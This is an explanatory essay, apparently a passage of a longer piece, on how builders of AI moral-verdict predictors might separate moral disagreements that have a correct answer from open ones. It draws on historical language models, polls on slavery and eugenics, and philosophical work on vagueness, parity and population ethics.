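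Modern influences also affect Talkie. The filters that Levine and colleagues used missed some later documents, so the model contains some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. They also trained it to converse by using one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers and another to chat with it, and they acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways. If Talkie gave a humane answer about slavery, that might partly reflect Claude's influence.

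Some models have earlier cutoffs. The comparison in *A Language Model from 1913* includes one trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. That range covers the last decades of the British dispute, but also includes 40 years of texts written in hindsight. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. The model reproduces its sources' views on ethnicity and social hierarchy, but Classical Chinese texts can contain little about the dispute over slavery in London or Charleston. The historical models in *ProgressGym* cover earlier centuries.

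Some of this work examines associations between words instead of verdicts. *TimeCapsule* (2026) mapped 50 terms from nineteenth-century writing about civilisation and empire. In a model of period text, "progress" was close to "conquest", "dominion" and "missionary", while in a modern model it was close to "improvement" and "invention". The contrast shows how differently the word was used, but two writers can both associate progress with empire and disagree about whether the connection is good, so the map does not show how opinion divided.

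### Testing Talkie's verdicts

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, did collect verdicts. They turned 12 moral questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", and had Talkie and GPT-5.5, a current model, complete each one 25 times with a one-word judgment and a reason. The topics included contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage, but not slavery.

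The two models gave opposing answers to 10 of the 12 questions. For example, Talkie's selected answer described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful" and attributed this to differences of race. The contrast is partly due to how the questions were chosen, because the team looked for contested ones and drew four from a pool on which public opinion had shifted a long way.

The team also compared Talkie with the earliest available polls. On the eight questions taken from Gallup, Talkie's usual verdict matched the majority of respondents five times. This is weak evidence, because guessing by coin toss would match five or more of the eight about 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, after Talkie's cutoff, so even a perfect match would not have shown that Talkie represented opinion in 1930. There are no Gallup polls from 1790 to check a model against.

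In 94 of its first 300 completions, GPT-5.5 judged the question itself instead of taking a position, and the researchers had to restrict it to two options to get a verdict. Talkie gave mixed answers on euthanasia and on hitting children. Either kind of output could be mistaken for a sign that the question is open, but GPT-5.5's may come from a modern assistant's training to avoid taking sides, and Talkie's may come from disagreement in old books or from the model being unreliable.

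The deeper problem is who wrote the books. Yakura and colleagues conclude that such a model extends what people wrote and preserved, and does not represent what "people in 1930" believed. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that 70 instances of Talkie, when asked about themselves, overwhelmingly described men, often Londoners, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. The training text for the 1913 model has a similar slant. Books from Harvard's library supply 97.7% of it. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, where a clerk took down the words of servants and labourers, supply 0.07%, and a collection of pamphlets less than 0.01%. Most of the text dates from after 1800, so a model that stopped in 1790 would have much less to train on.

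Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, criticise Talkie on these grounds. They asked it whether it would let a black professor teach its child, and it answered that it would not and that the races should be kept apart. They worry that a casual user will take such an answer for what everyone thought in 1930, when it is at best the opinion of a narrow group. They point out that historians have pieced together the lives of enslaved people from colonial ledgers by a kind of interpretation the model can't do. A ledger may list a woman's name, age and price, but it doesn't record her opinions, so a model can't learn them from it.

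Their worry about users has some experimental support. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. The Talkie group's average rating of how much people 100 years ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 out of 7 before the conversation to 4.66 afterwards. The GPT-5.5 group's fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The participants may have gained a more accurate view of the past, but they got it from a model whose makers never sampled the people of 1930. A model of 1790 could mislead users about slavery in the same way, by presenting the division among people who published as the division among everyone.

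Polay and colleagues criticise Talkie's makers for doing little to restrain its bigoted output. *TimeCapsule* argues against such restraint, because a Victorian model stripped of its racial and imperial assumptions would be useless for studying how those assumptions arose. For a moral verdict predictor, it is probably better to add a label stating whose writing the model learned from, which Polay and colleagues also recommend. Removing the bigotry would make the model look wiser than its sources and hide the error that a historian wants to examine.

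### What slavery can and cannot establish

Londoners were divided over slavery in 1790. If owning people was wrong then, the question had a correct answer despite the division, and this one counterexample refutes the rule that divided opinion means there is no answer. The premise that slavery was wrong is a moral judgment that the history alone does not establish. A relativist could reject it if she thought that only the standards of 1790 determined what was wrong in 1790. She would then have to say whose standards she meant, since planters and the people they owned lived on the same estates and may have held different standards.

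The case does not show that any particular minority today is right. Abolitionists held a minority view in many places, but so did George Fitzhugh, a Virginian who argued in the 1850s that slavery was a good arrangement for white labourers too. Most other defenders of slavery would not go that far, and later generations did not adopt his view. People remember the minorities that turned out to be right, but supporters of any unpopular cause can compare themselves to the abolitionists, so the comparison does not support one cause over another.

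A current predictor is unlikely to go wrong about slavery itself. Present-day assistants readily condemn it, and their developers expect them to. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow written rules for their behaviour, includes sample answers to a user who suggests that slavery helped economic development. The good answer is that no economic benefit could justify treating human beings as property. The bad one is that slavery gave "structure and purpose" to people who might otherwise have struggled, which is close to what Calhoun told the Senate. An assistant can learn to reject that argument about slavery and still fail to reject a similar one in a current dispute, because its training data contain a near-unanimous verdict on slavery but not on the dispute.

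The risk is therefore greater in present disputes with a similar structure, where the people surveyed may benefit from a practice and those it harms have no say. Surveys about meat-eating can't include the animals, and national polls about immigration rarely include the people who want to come.

Forced labour in prisons is closer still. In November 2024, a California measure to ban involuntary servitude as a punishment for crime failed with about 47% of the vote. People serving sentences in the state's prisons could not vote on it. On the same day, about 61% of Nevada's voters approved a similar change, on a ballot that used the word "slavery", which California's did not. Under the 40% to 60% rule, a predictor trained on the Californian votes would label forced prison labour contested and one trained on the Nevadan votes would label it wrong, but neither label would show whether it is wrong.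 The exclusion of prisoners is a reason to look harder at the arguments for the practice, though its defenders can say, as Calhoun could not, that a court convicted the workers of a crime.

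## How to recognise disagreement that ought to be resolved

To learn which side has the better case in a dispute like the one over forced prison labour, a designer has to find out how people formed their opinions and how well those opinions hold up under challenge. The literature on moral disagreement and moral progress suggests at least five tests. Each can mislead, so passing one should raise a designer's confidence in a verdict without settling the matter.

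### Distorting factors

A disagreement may need resolving if something other than good reasons explains what one side believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the distorting factors that realists usually mention, including factual error, self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection. Anyone can accuse an opponent of these, so each accusation needs its own evidence.

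Factual error is the easiest to check. A researcher can ask people what they believe about the facts, correct their mistakes and see whether their verdicts change. She could detect self-interest by comparing people who have a stake in a practice with similar people who don't. Better still, she could follow the same people as their stake changes, such as before and after they inherit shares in a company that depends on the practice. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have suggested that self-interest helps explain why people disagree more about ethics than about many other subjects, since everyone has a motive to resist a moral view that condemns their own conduct.

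A person may be prejudiced if she judges two groups differently in otherwise similar cases. Elizabeth Anderson gives an example in the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). Condorcet, the author of the jury theorem, was a feminist and an abolitionist. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, because denying those rights was a violation. He agreed that slavery was also a grievous violation, but his plan would have kept most people born into slavery enslaved for decades.

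Condorcet had largely imagined the dangers he could have cited to distinguish sudden emancipation from votes for women, as Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. He pictured freed people forming mobs, taking revenge and wrecking the plantation economy, and he supposed that their former masters, despite a record of rape and murder, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson attributes this to his privilege and his isolation from the people concerned. Lack of imagination is the hardest factor to prove, because a critic has to show that someone overlooked possibilities that a less biased person would have noticed. In another of Anderson's examples, white abolitionists attributed freed people's shorter working hours to laziness. It didn't occur to them that people might want to recover from injuries, grow their own food and be with their families.

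Applied to slavery, this test counts heavily against the planters, who lived off it, and against Londoners who believed Robert Norris's account of singing and dancing on the slave ships. It counts less against the schoolmaster with no money in slavery, unless someone can show that he was prejudiced or misinformed. The test can also mislead, because a belief with a suspect origin may be true. In the early twentieth century, American doctors had a financial interest in condemning patent medicines, which competed with their services. They were still right that it was wrong to sell parents a soothing syrup for babies without warning that it contained morphine.

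### Excluding the people most affected

A discussion among people who don't bear the burdens of a practice can go wrong even if everyone in it is sincere. An investigator can test for this by comparing the people the practice affects with the people whose opinions counted, then looking for what anyone left out said or did about the practice.

The reasons for the test come largely from Anderson's work on abolition. She argues that people who hold power over others without having to answer to them tend to confuse what is right with what they want, often without noticing. Good arguments rarely correct this, because powerful people can safely ignore them. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, therefore stresses contention, which includes litigation, protest and revolution as well as argument. Contention makes it harder for powerful people to carry on as usual and gives them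 information they lacked. She compares such methods to double-blind drug trials, which don't guarantee a true result but justify more confidence in it.

Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were better off than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to seek masters. This is strong evidence against the claim, even for people who don't share Anderson's moral views. Black abolitionists also challenged their white allies, many of whom objected mainly to the cruelty of slavery and thought they owed slaves pity and protection. Black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights instead. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States similarly contested their terms of work after emancipation, and won more freedom than many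 white abolitionists' theoretical arguments would have given them.

Tam objects that one of Anderson's main cases, the British abolition of the slave trade, doesn't fit her theory. Enslaved people did not take part equally or directly in the campaign in Britain, whose founders, petitioners and sugar boycotters were mostly white Britons. Tam thinks many Britons already understood that slavery was wrong but went along with the trade because it was a national norm, until campaigners appealed to national honour. If that is right, a society can improve without hearing directly from the people it has wronged. A survey in the 1780s might even have found that many people condemned the trade while doing nothing to stop it. Excluding enslaved people would still have left gaps in what Britons knew, so the objection weakens Anderson's explanation of progress more than it weakens the test.

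Consulting the excluded people doesn't always give a clear answer. In 1909, when British women could not vote in parliamentary elections, the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League collected more than 300,000 signatures against letting them do so. An investigator who took that petition as the view of the excluded would have been misled. Some of those affected can't take part at all. Cattle could not protest against the cruelty that Parliament outlawed in 1822, so contention can't be the only way to discover a wrong. In the dispute over abortion, people disagree about whether a fetus's interests count, so an investigator can't list the excluded parties without taking a side.

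### Whether arguments move people in one direction

If people who hear the arguments and evidence mostly change their minds in the same direction, the better reasons may be on that side. Ideally, a researcher would follow the same people over time and make sure they heard the best case for each view. The evidence from the history of slavery is mainly anecdotal. John Newton, who had captained slave ships, and Angelina Grimké, whose family owned slaves in South Carolina, both became abolitionists, and few well-known abolitionists made the opposite journey. White Southern opinion as a whole hardened in favour of slavery, but Southern states suppressed abolitionist writing, so many people there heard only one side.

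Polls show how opinion changes over time, although they usually question different people each time. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between white and black people. The share was 20% in 1968, 48% in 1991, 64% in 1997 and 94% in 2021, though Gallup changed the wording of the question somewhat over the years. In 1991, when 42% disapproved, a predictor that used the 40% to 60% rule would have labelled such marriages contested.

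Part of the rise came from older people dying and younger people taking their place, but that can't fully explain the increase of 16 points between 1991 and 1997. Roughly one adult in eight in 1997 had come of age or immigrated since 1991. Even if all these newcomers approved and everyone who died had disapproved, approval would have risen by only about ten points. Sampling error might account for some of the rest, but many people probably changed their answer. Gallup's figures don't show whether they did so because of an argument, a new son-in-law, or a wish not to sound racist to an interviewer.

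A Swedish team led by Pontus Strimling has tested whether the available arguments predict how opinion will change. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) set out the theory, which assumes that nearly everyone accepts arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments about purity, loyalty or authority matter mainly to conservatives. An opinion that is easier to defend with the widely accepted arguments should therefore gain support among both liberals and conservatives.

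In a 2019 study, researchers scored how well 15 kinds of moral argument applied to each side of an issue and compared the scores with 44 years of American polls. The study covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Positions with a stronger connection to harm and fairness gained support, and the stronger the connection, the faster they gained it. Support for gay rights rose quickly because its opponents relied mostly on arguments about authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved more slowly because both sides had powerful arguments.

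*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding beyond the United States, using an analysis of 33 issues in 94 societies that was registered in advance. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty again predicted the direction of change, especially in societies that rely on them more. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published forecasts for 2020 before the survey data came out, which is a harder test than explaining old trends. They also published forecasts up to 2030.

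These studies don't show that the arguments caused the change. Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested this in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, an experiment in which 375 people read arguments on nine issues. Arguments based on care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, whereas more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. Evidence from everyday conversation is less clear. Eriksson and colleagues found that the relationship between Americans' opinions and how often they said they discussed politics differed between liberals and conservatives.

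Even if the theory is correct, it explains opinion change by what people already accept, which might be wrong. If nearly everyone cared about purity and few cared about fairness, the same process would move opinion the other way. Someone who thinks morality is mainly about harm and fairness can read the trend as progress, but the polls don't establish that view of morality.

One-way movement can also be temporary. American opponents of alcohol argued that it caused harm, pointing to drunken husbands and hungry children, and won over one state after another. By 1919 enough states had ratified a constitutional amendment for national prohibition, and nearly all eventually did, but the country repealed it in 1933. An observer who trusted the direction of change would have supported prohibition in 1919 and opposed it in 1933.

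### The long trend towards liberal values

Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) argues for moral realism from much longer trends. Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery, once widely accepted, is now illegal in every country, and torture, conquest and denying women the vote have all lost support. Huemer thinks these changes are too coherent to be accidental, because they fit an outlook that treats people as moral equals and have continued in the same direction for centuries in nearly every society.

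An explanation that works for one change may not work for the others. Slavery might have declined because it suited farming better than industry, but that would not explain why women gained the vote. Huemer concludes that people are slowly discovering that liberal values are correct, much as societies with different creation stories came to accept the same astronomy. He adds that liberal values don't look like the product of bias, since we would expect both evolution and culture to make people favour their own group.

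Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that antirealism explains the historical record better. Huemer's inference is doubtful partly because societies influence one another. The historian Christopher Brown, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, maintains that a lasting and successful campaign against slavery arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If any society would discover that slavery is wrong given enough time, several such campaigns should have arisen independently. If Brown is right, the bans on slavery now in force in every country are closer to one observation than to nearly two hundred, because countries did not reach them independently. However, enslaved people resisted in many societies, so the idea that slavery was unacceptable arose more than once, even if a successful campaign did not.

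Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a different explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They propose that humans evolved a flexible moral psychology. People who believe they face disease, scarcity or hostile outsiders tend to restrict moral concern to their own group, while people who feel secure can extend it to others. This would explain why progress can reverse when politicians convince a majority that a minority threatens them. Huemer had already rejected a similar idea, arguing that aristocrats were rich and secure but not liberal. His objection is incomplete, because aristocrats who lived off their peasants had other reasons to oppose equality. But Buchanan and Powell's explanation of when moral concern widens does not by itself show that widening it is an improvement.

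Recent surveys suggest that the trend is uneven. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) compared answers to the World Values Survey from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that national values diverged, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, and that rich Western countries moved away from the rest. But neighbouring countries became more alike.

Countries can diverge while they all move in the same direction. If support for gay rights rises from 10% to 70% in one country and from 10% to 20% in another, the two countries end up 50 points apart, although both have become more tolerant. Different speeds would fit Strimling and colleagues' finding that widely accepted arguments have more effect in some societies than in others. They would fit Huemer's prediction of convergence less well, although he allows that convergence might take centuries.

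### Exceptions to accepted principles

People who defend a practice sometimes have to exempt it from principles they apply everywhere else. To show this, a critic needs evidence that the defenders accept the principle, that it covers the practice, and that no relevant difference justifies the exception. The Germantown Quakers pointed out that slaveholders condemned kidnapping when the victims were white, comparing enslaved Africans to sailors captured by the Turks. Defenders of slavery usually replied that Africans were different, but this reply depended on claims about Africans' abilities that anyone could compare with how Africans actually lived.

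Exposing an inconsistency doesn't show which belief to give up. George Fitzhugh, who thought slavery would suit white labourers too, was more consistent than planters who would enslave only black people, but his view was worse. Some apparent exceptions are justified. Denying children the vote seems to break the principle that every citizen should have one, but a five-year-old's age is a relevant difference.

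The test may not persuade anyone either. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson argued that appeals to the Golden Rule settled little between American slaveholders and their opponents. Slaveholders accepted the rule but disputed how it applied. A master could claim that if he were unfit to govern himself, he would want someone to govern him.

### Impartial and informed reflection

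A more ambitious test is whether a verdict would survive reflection by impartial people who knew the relevant facts. In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher describes such reflection as an ideal conversation. Everyone a practice affects takes part, nobody relies on false factual beliefs, and each participant looks for an outcome the others can live with. Kitcher sees moral progress as solving problems in the way people live, without assuming that there is a final moral code to reach. For him, a complaint identifies a genuine problem if the participants would endorse it.

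Kitcher recognises that oppressed people may accept the role that society gives them, which he calls false consciousness. This might explain why some women signed the petition against their own right to vote. But an investigator who can dismiss any inconvenient testimony as false consciousness can get whatever result she wants. She would need independent evidence of false consciousness, for example that women who had seen how voting worked elsewhere no longer agreed with the petition.

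Nobody can hold the ideal conversation, so the evidence must come from approximations. In the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, a random sample of citizens read balanced briefing papers, discuss an issue together and answer the same questions before and after. Any change in their answers indicates how more information and discussion would change public opinion. But a few days of discussion are unlikely to remove a lifelong prejudice, and the organisers decide what counts as balanced.

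Slavery would probably fail Kitcher's test, because it is hard to see what terms the planters could have offered that the people they owned would have accepted. A defender of slavery could object that the rules of the test's ideal conversation already assume that a slave's agreement matters. The test is most misleading when an investigator uses the opinion of educated people in place of that conversation, as the history of eugenics shows.

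### Eugenics

Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In the early twentieth century, many biologists, university presidents and social reformers supported them. John Maynard Keynes was a director of Britain's Eugenics Society, and the socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb also favoured eugenics. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about 30 other American states eventually followed.

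In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had classified as feeble-minded. Ten years later, about two thirds of Americans polled for *Fortune* magazine supported sterilising "mental defectives". American authorities sterilised more than 60,000 people in all.

An observer in 1937 who trusted educated opinion or the direction of change would probably have called compulsory sterilisation progress. Looking at the type of argument would not have helped her see the mistake, since eugenicists claimed to prevent harm by sparing children from misery. Testing for distorting factors might have misled her further. Some of the most organised opposition came from the Catholic Church, and a secular reformer could easily have dismissed it as dogma while overlooking her own prejudice against the poor.

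She would have done better to ask who had been excluded. The people the laws targeted had almost no say in them, and even Buck's lawyer had once sat on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her. Eugenicists also made an exception to the principle that doctors shouldn't operate on people without their consent. They could defend the exception only with claims about heredity, and in Buck's case the evidence was poor. The court counted her infant daughter as a third generation of "imbeciles", but the girl later made her school's honour roll.

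Buchanan argued in 2007 that many eugenicists had fairly ordinary values and went wrong largely because of false beliefs spread by respected scientists and institutions. If he was right, education offered little protection, because it was one of the ways people acquired those beliefs. A designer who gives extra weight to educated respondents would need to check their factual beliefs, and in 1927 that would have meant questioning the leading experts.

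### The charge of circularity

Someone who still defended slavery in 1833 could object that calling abolition progress assumes slavery was wrong, which he denies. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) answers this objection by judging a change by how it came about. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She identifies two such processes, reducing bias and experiments in living, in which people adopt new norms and find out what it is like to live by them.

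Emancipation was an experiment of this kind. Its opponents had predicted that black people could not cope with freedom, and those who freed themselves or served as soldiers gave evidence against this. A slaveholder could see that the prediction had failed without first agreeing that slavery was wrong. Other results were harder to interpret. When freed people left the sugar plantations to grow their own food, planters considered the experiment a failure, but someone who thought people should be able to choose their work could consider it a success.

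Judging the process avoids assuming that slavery was wrong, but it requires other assumptions. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics episode, Anderson describes moral principles as those that people could all accept together. On that view, every escape was evidence against slavery. Aristotle, who believed that some people were natural slaves, would not have agreed. Requiring that everyone have an equal say therefore assumes much of what abolitionists were trying to prove. Requiring that bias be reduced assumes less, because even slaveholders distrusted the judgment of anyone with a stake in the sale when they bought a horse. The tests assume least about the disputed question when they use standards that both sides already apply elsewhere.

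Other philosophers accept some circularity and deny that it is a fault. People can't check their eyesight without relying on their senses at some point. A person using reflective equilibrium likewise tests her opinion of slavery against her opinions of theft, cruelty and breaking up families, and against what she knows about enslaved people. If that opinion fits the rest, it has more support than her conviction alone would give it.

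A slaveholder can also use reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting one's beliefs until they fit together. Anderson thinks that it did not clearly favour the abolitionists in the United States, because white people on both sides shared many authoritarian, biblical and racist premises. But some of those premises were factual claims, and the conduct of black people kept contradicting them. A slaveholder who still believed that black people were incapable of freedom had to explain away a growing number of free black farmers, soldiers and writers.

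The force of the objection depends on one's view of what morality is. For realists, the stakes include whether anyone can make sense of moral progress and backsliding at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Relativists can use the tests to find out whether a society lives up to its own standards. Expressivists and error theorists don't expect a neutral proof that abolition was progress, but they can still use the tests to expose false factual beliefs.

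## Moral questions that are open

A designer needs a positive reason to call a disputed question open. Even if the designer applies all five tests and finds no sign that either side was biased, had silenced anyone or was making an exception for itself, the tests may have missed a mistake.

### Missing facts

Whether it is wrong to let a caught trout suffocate instead of killing it with a quick blow depends on what the trout feels. The Prindle Institute's *The Feelings of Fish* reports a study that found the average rainbow trout suffers for around 10 minutes when taken out of water. That estimate relies on inferring a fish's experience from its body and behaviour, and not everyone accepts that inference. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers to the 2020 PhilPapers survey, though not all answered every question. On whether some fish are conscious, 65% said yes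 or leaned towards it, and 15% said no or leaned towards it. For flies, the figures were 35% and 38%.

Like the question about boiling lobsters alive, this one may have an answer that nobody has established yet. Even if we could never find out what a trout feels, that would not make the question indeterminate.

### Vague concepts

Suppose a judge is sentencing a shoplifter, for whom one night in jail would be fair and 40 years would be excessive. Adding a single day never seems to turn a fair sentence into an excessive one, but anyone who starts from one night and applies that principle about 14,600 times will conclude that 40 years is fair. The principle must therefore fail at some point between the two, but nobody can say on which day.

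Philosophers explain this in three main ways. On the semantic theory, which 52% of respondents to the PhilPapers question accepted or leaned towards, people have never defined "excessive" precisely enough to settle borderline cases. On the metaphysical theory (21%), the world has no sharp boundary there. On the epistemic theory (24%), one exact day makes the sentence excessive, but nobody can find out which day it is. The question of whether a borderline sentence is excessive therefore has no determinate answer on the first two theories, but has an unknowable one on the third.

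A researcher could look for vagueness by asking people whether sentences of many different lengths are excessive. If the share who say yes climbs smoothly from 2% for a week to 98% for ten years, an even split at 14 months is unsurprising. The curve is only a hint of vagueness, because it would also appear if each person had an exact limit in mind and only one of them was right.

### Values that cannot be ranked

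A health authority can afford either to relieve the chronic pain of ten elderly patients or to restore one child's sight. An official who knows all the medical facts might judge that neither option is better. Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices*, describes a way to test whether such options are equally good, called the small improvement argument. Suppose that the same money would now treat eleven patients:

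1. Treating ten patients is neither better nor worse than restoring the child's sight.
2. Treating eleven is better than treating ten.
3. Treating eleven is not better than restoring the child's sight.
4. If treating ten were exactly as good as restoring the child's sight, treating eleven would be better than restoring it, which contradicts step 3. So the two are not equally good.
5. Therefore, treating ten is not better than, worse than or equal to restoring the child's sight.

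Joseph Raz would call the two options incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, he uses the word for options that nobody can rank. Chang uses it only for values that have no common unit, and points out that people can often rank those. For example, no unit measures apple pie against a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argued that options like the health authority's can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She called this fourth relation being "on a par".

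The weak point is step 3. An official who was merely unsure which option was better would still be unsure after one patient was added, because one patient is too few to settle a large doubt. She could say only that she can't tell whether treating eleven is better, which is not enough for the argument. Chang replies with cases in which the chooser can't be ignorant. A diner who finds neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier may still find neither tastier after adding whipped cream to the pie, and she is the authority on what tastes good to her. Chang extends the conclusion to other hard choices, but nobody has the same authority over how a child's sight compares with other people's pain.

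Other critics think that vagueness explains these cases. In another argument for parity, Chang starts with an artist plainly worse than Mozart and improves him in small steps until he rivals Michelangelo. She claims that no small step could make him stop being comparable with Mozart. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that her argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much like the argument that seems to prove that removing single grains never destroys a heap. Chang denies that hard choices are indeterminate. If they were, she argues, a person could reasonably settle them arbitrarily, and they would not be hard.

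### Several permissible options

A lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning strangers, who are equally far away. She may save either, but she must not stand and watch. If researchers asked 100 people which stranger she ought to save, and allowed only "the one on the left" or "the one on the right", the answers might split 50 to 50. The split would arise because the question presupposes that only one choice is right, not because the moral answer is unknown or indeterminate. If the researchers asked whether she may save the stranger on the left, nearly everyone would say yes.

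### Arguments that nobody has answered

Some moral questions are open because strong arguments lead to incompatible conclusions. In one example, ten billion people have excellent lives, with a well-being of 100 on some scale. A world with twice as many people, each 10% worse off, seems better, because each person loses little and many more people exist. After 44 such steps, the population is about 10²³ and well-being is about 1, a level at which life is barely worth living. If every step is an improvement, this final world is better than the original one. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

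Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, while others reject one of the steps or deny that the steps together lead to it. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang proposes that parity explains what goes wrong in the argument, while keeping the idea that a large gain in numbers can compensate for a small loss in quality. None of these responses has won general agreement. The question may have an answer, but anyone who claims to know it should respond to those who disagree.

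### The realist's concession

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the moral realists David Brink, Nicholas Sturgeon and Russ Shafer-Landau allow that some disputed moral questions have no objectively correct answer, because of vagueness or incommensurable values, but insist that others do. A realist can therefore say that slavery was wrong and also that there is no exact day at which a shoplifter's sentence becomes excessive.

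Don Loeb and Folke Tersman object that appealing to vagueness doesn't help with the disputes that trouble realists most. Competent people argue most fiercely about questions that don't look vague. If these questions were vague, such people would probably notice and stop being confident, just as nobody campaigns for the view that 14 months is excessive and 13 is not.

Some evidence suggests that vagueness explains part of the dispute over abortion. Boespflug (2025), whose charts appear in *ethics data*, surveyed 364 philosophers, most of them ethicists. Among those who took a side, 91% thought abortion should be legal in the first trimester, 82.5% in the second and 51% in the third. We would expect that decline if a fetus gradually acquires whatever makes killing it wrong. But someone who thinks a fetus has a full right to life from conception is not confused about a borderline case, so vagueness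 doesn't explain her disagreement with the majority. Loeb and Tersman's objection therefore stands for much of the abortion dispute. It also gives designers a reason not to treat heated disagreement as a sign that a question is indeterminate.

### Eating meat

Some people think eating meat repeats the pattern of slavery, and others think it raises an open question about which beings matter morally. Peter Singer, who made the best-known case against eating meat, argues that modern farming makes animals miserable from birth to slaughter, so vegetarianism is morally required in most circumstances (summarised in Ashbach 2022). An essay in Cato Unbound says that 74 billion animals are slaughtered for food each year, and that people would call the conditions on factory farms torture if the victims were human.

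The comparison between factory farming and slavery is strongest when its proponents set out their reasoning. They argue that causing great suffering for a small benefit is wrong, that factory farms cause great suffering, and that most people in rich countries could eat well without them. Disregarding that suffering only because the victims belong to another species seems no better than disregarding it because of their race. Meat-eaters also benefit from factory farming, the animals can't object in surveys, and many people who buy bacon would report a neighbour who kept a dog the way farmers keep pigs.

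Defenders of meat-eating can reply that moral status depends on a being's capacities, such as the ability to make moral claims, keep promises and plan a life. Slaveholders said that Africans lacked these abilities, and enslaved people repeatedly proved them wrong. Pigs do lack them, and no discovery is likely to show otherwise. On this view, the comparison overlooks that the defence of slavery was discredited because its claim about abilities was false.

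Critics answer that babies can't keep promises either. Defenders may say that babies belong to a kind of being that normally develops these abilities, and critics ask why an animal's kind should matter more than its pain. Even if a pig matters less than a person, it might still matter enough to limit what farmers may do to it. Evan Williams, in a paper discussed below, supposes that a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person and that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. Killing 100 million pigs a year in the United States would then be as serious as killing a million people. Someone who thinks that only beings above some threshold have a right to life would reject the proportionality, though the threshold might be low enough to include pigs.

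"Is it wrong to eat meat?" also combines several questions. A Prindle Institute column sets out an argument that it might be wrong for everyone to eat meat but not for any one person, because one person's choice may make nothing worse. *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?* (Budolfson, 2015) examines whether the standard arguments against eating that meat succeed. A person could therefore condemn factory farms, accept painless killing and be unsure whether eating a single pork chop is wrong.

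Euthanasia is less like slavery, because the patient can usually speak for herself and nobody doubts that she matters morally. Supporters appeal to her suffering and her right to choose, while opponents fear that disabled and elderly people will feel pressure to die. Evidence from places where euthanasia is legal can show how often people feel that pressure, but not how much continued suffering is justified to protect them from it. The choice also differs from the lifeguard's, since many opponents think that killing the patient is wrong even if she asks for it.

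### What philosophers believe

Philosophers who know the arguments are less divided about several of these questions than people tend to think. The table gives the percentage of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Most common answer | Main alternative | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% | 6% |
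| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% | 7% |
| Diverting a trolley to kill one instead of five | Divert, 63% | Don't divert, 13% | 25% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% | 23% |
| Eating animals in ordinary circumstances | Permissible, 48% | Impermissible, up to 45% | 13% |

The 45% figure combines the 26% who favoured vegetarianism with the 18% who favoured veganism, and a few people may have chosen both. Philosophers were also divided over moral theory, with 37% favouring virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism.

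Boespflug found clear majorities on most of about 100 issues. Among specialists in euthanasia or assisted dying who took a side, 80% thought voluntary active euthanasia morally permissible. Most respondents condemned eating factory-farmed meat, but the results were very different for humanely raised meat. The even split over eating meat in the PhilPapers survey may therefore partly reflect what respondents took "ordinary circumstances" to mean. A second survey, answered by 48 of the 136 ethicists invited from randomly chosen American institutions, gave similar results. All its respondents called chattel slavery immoral.

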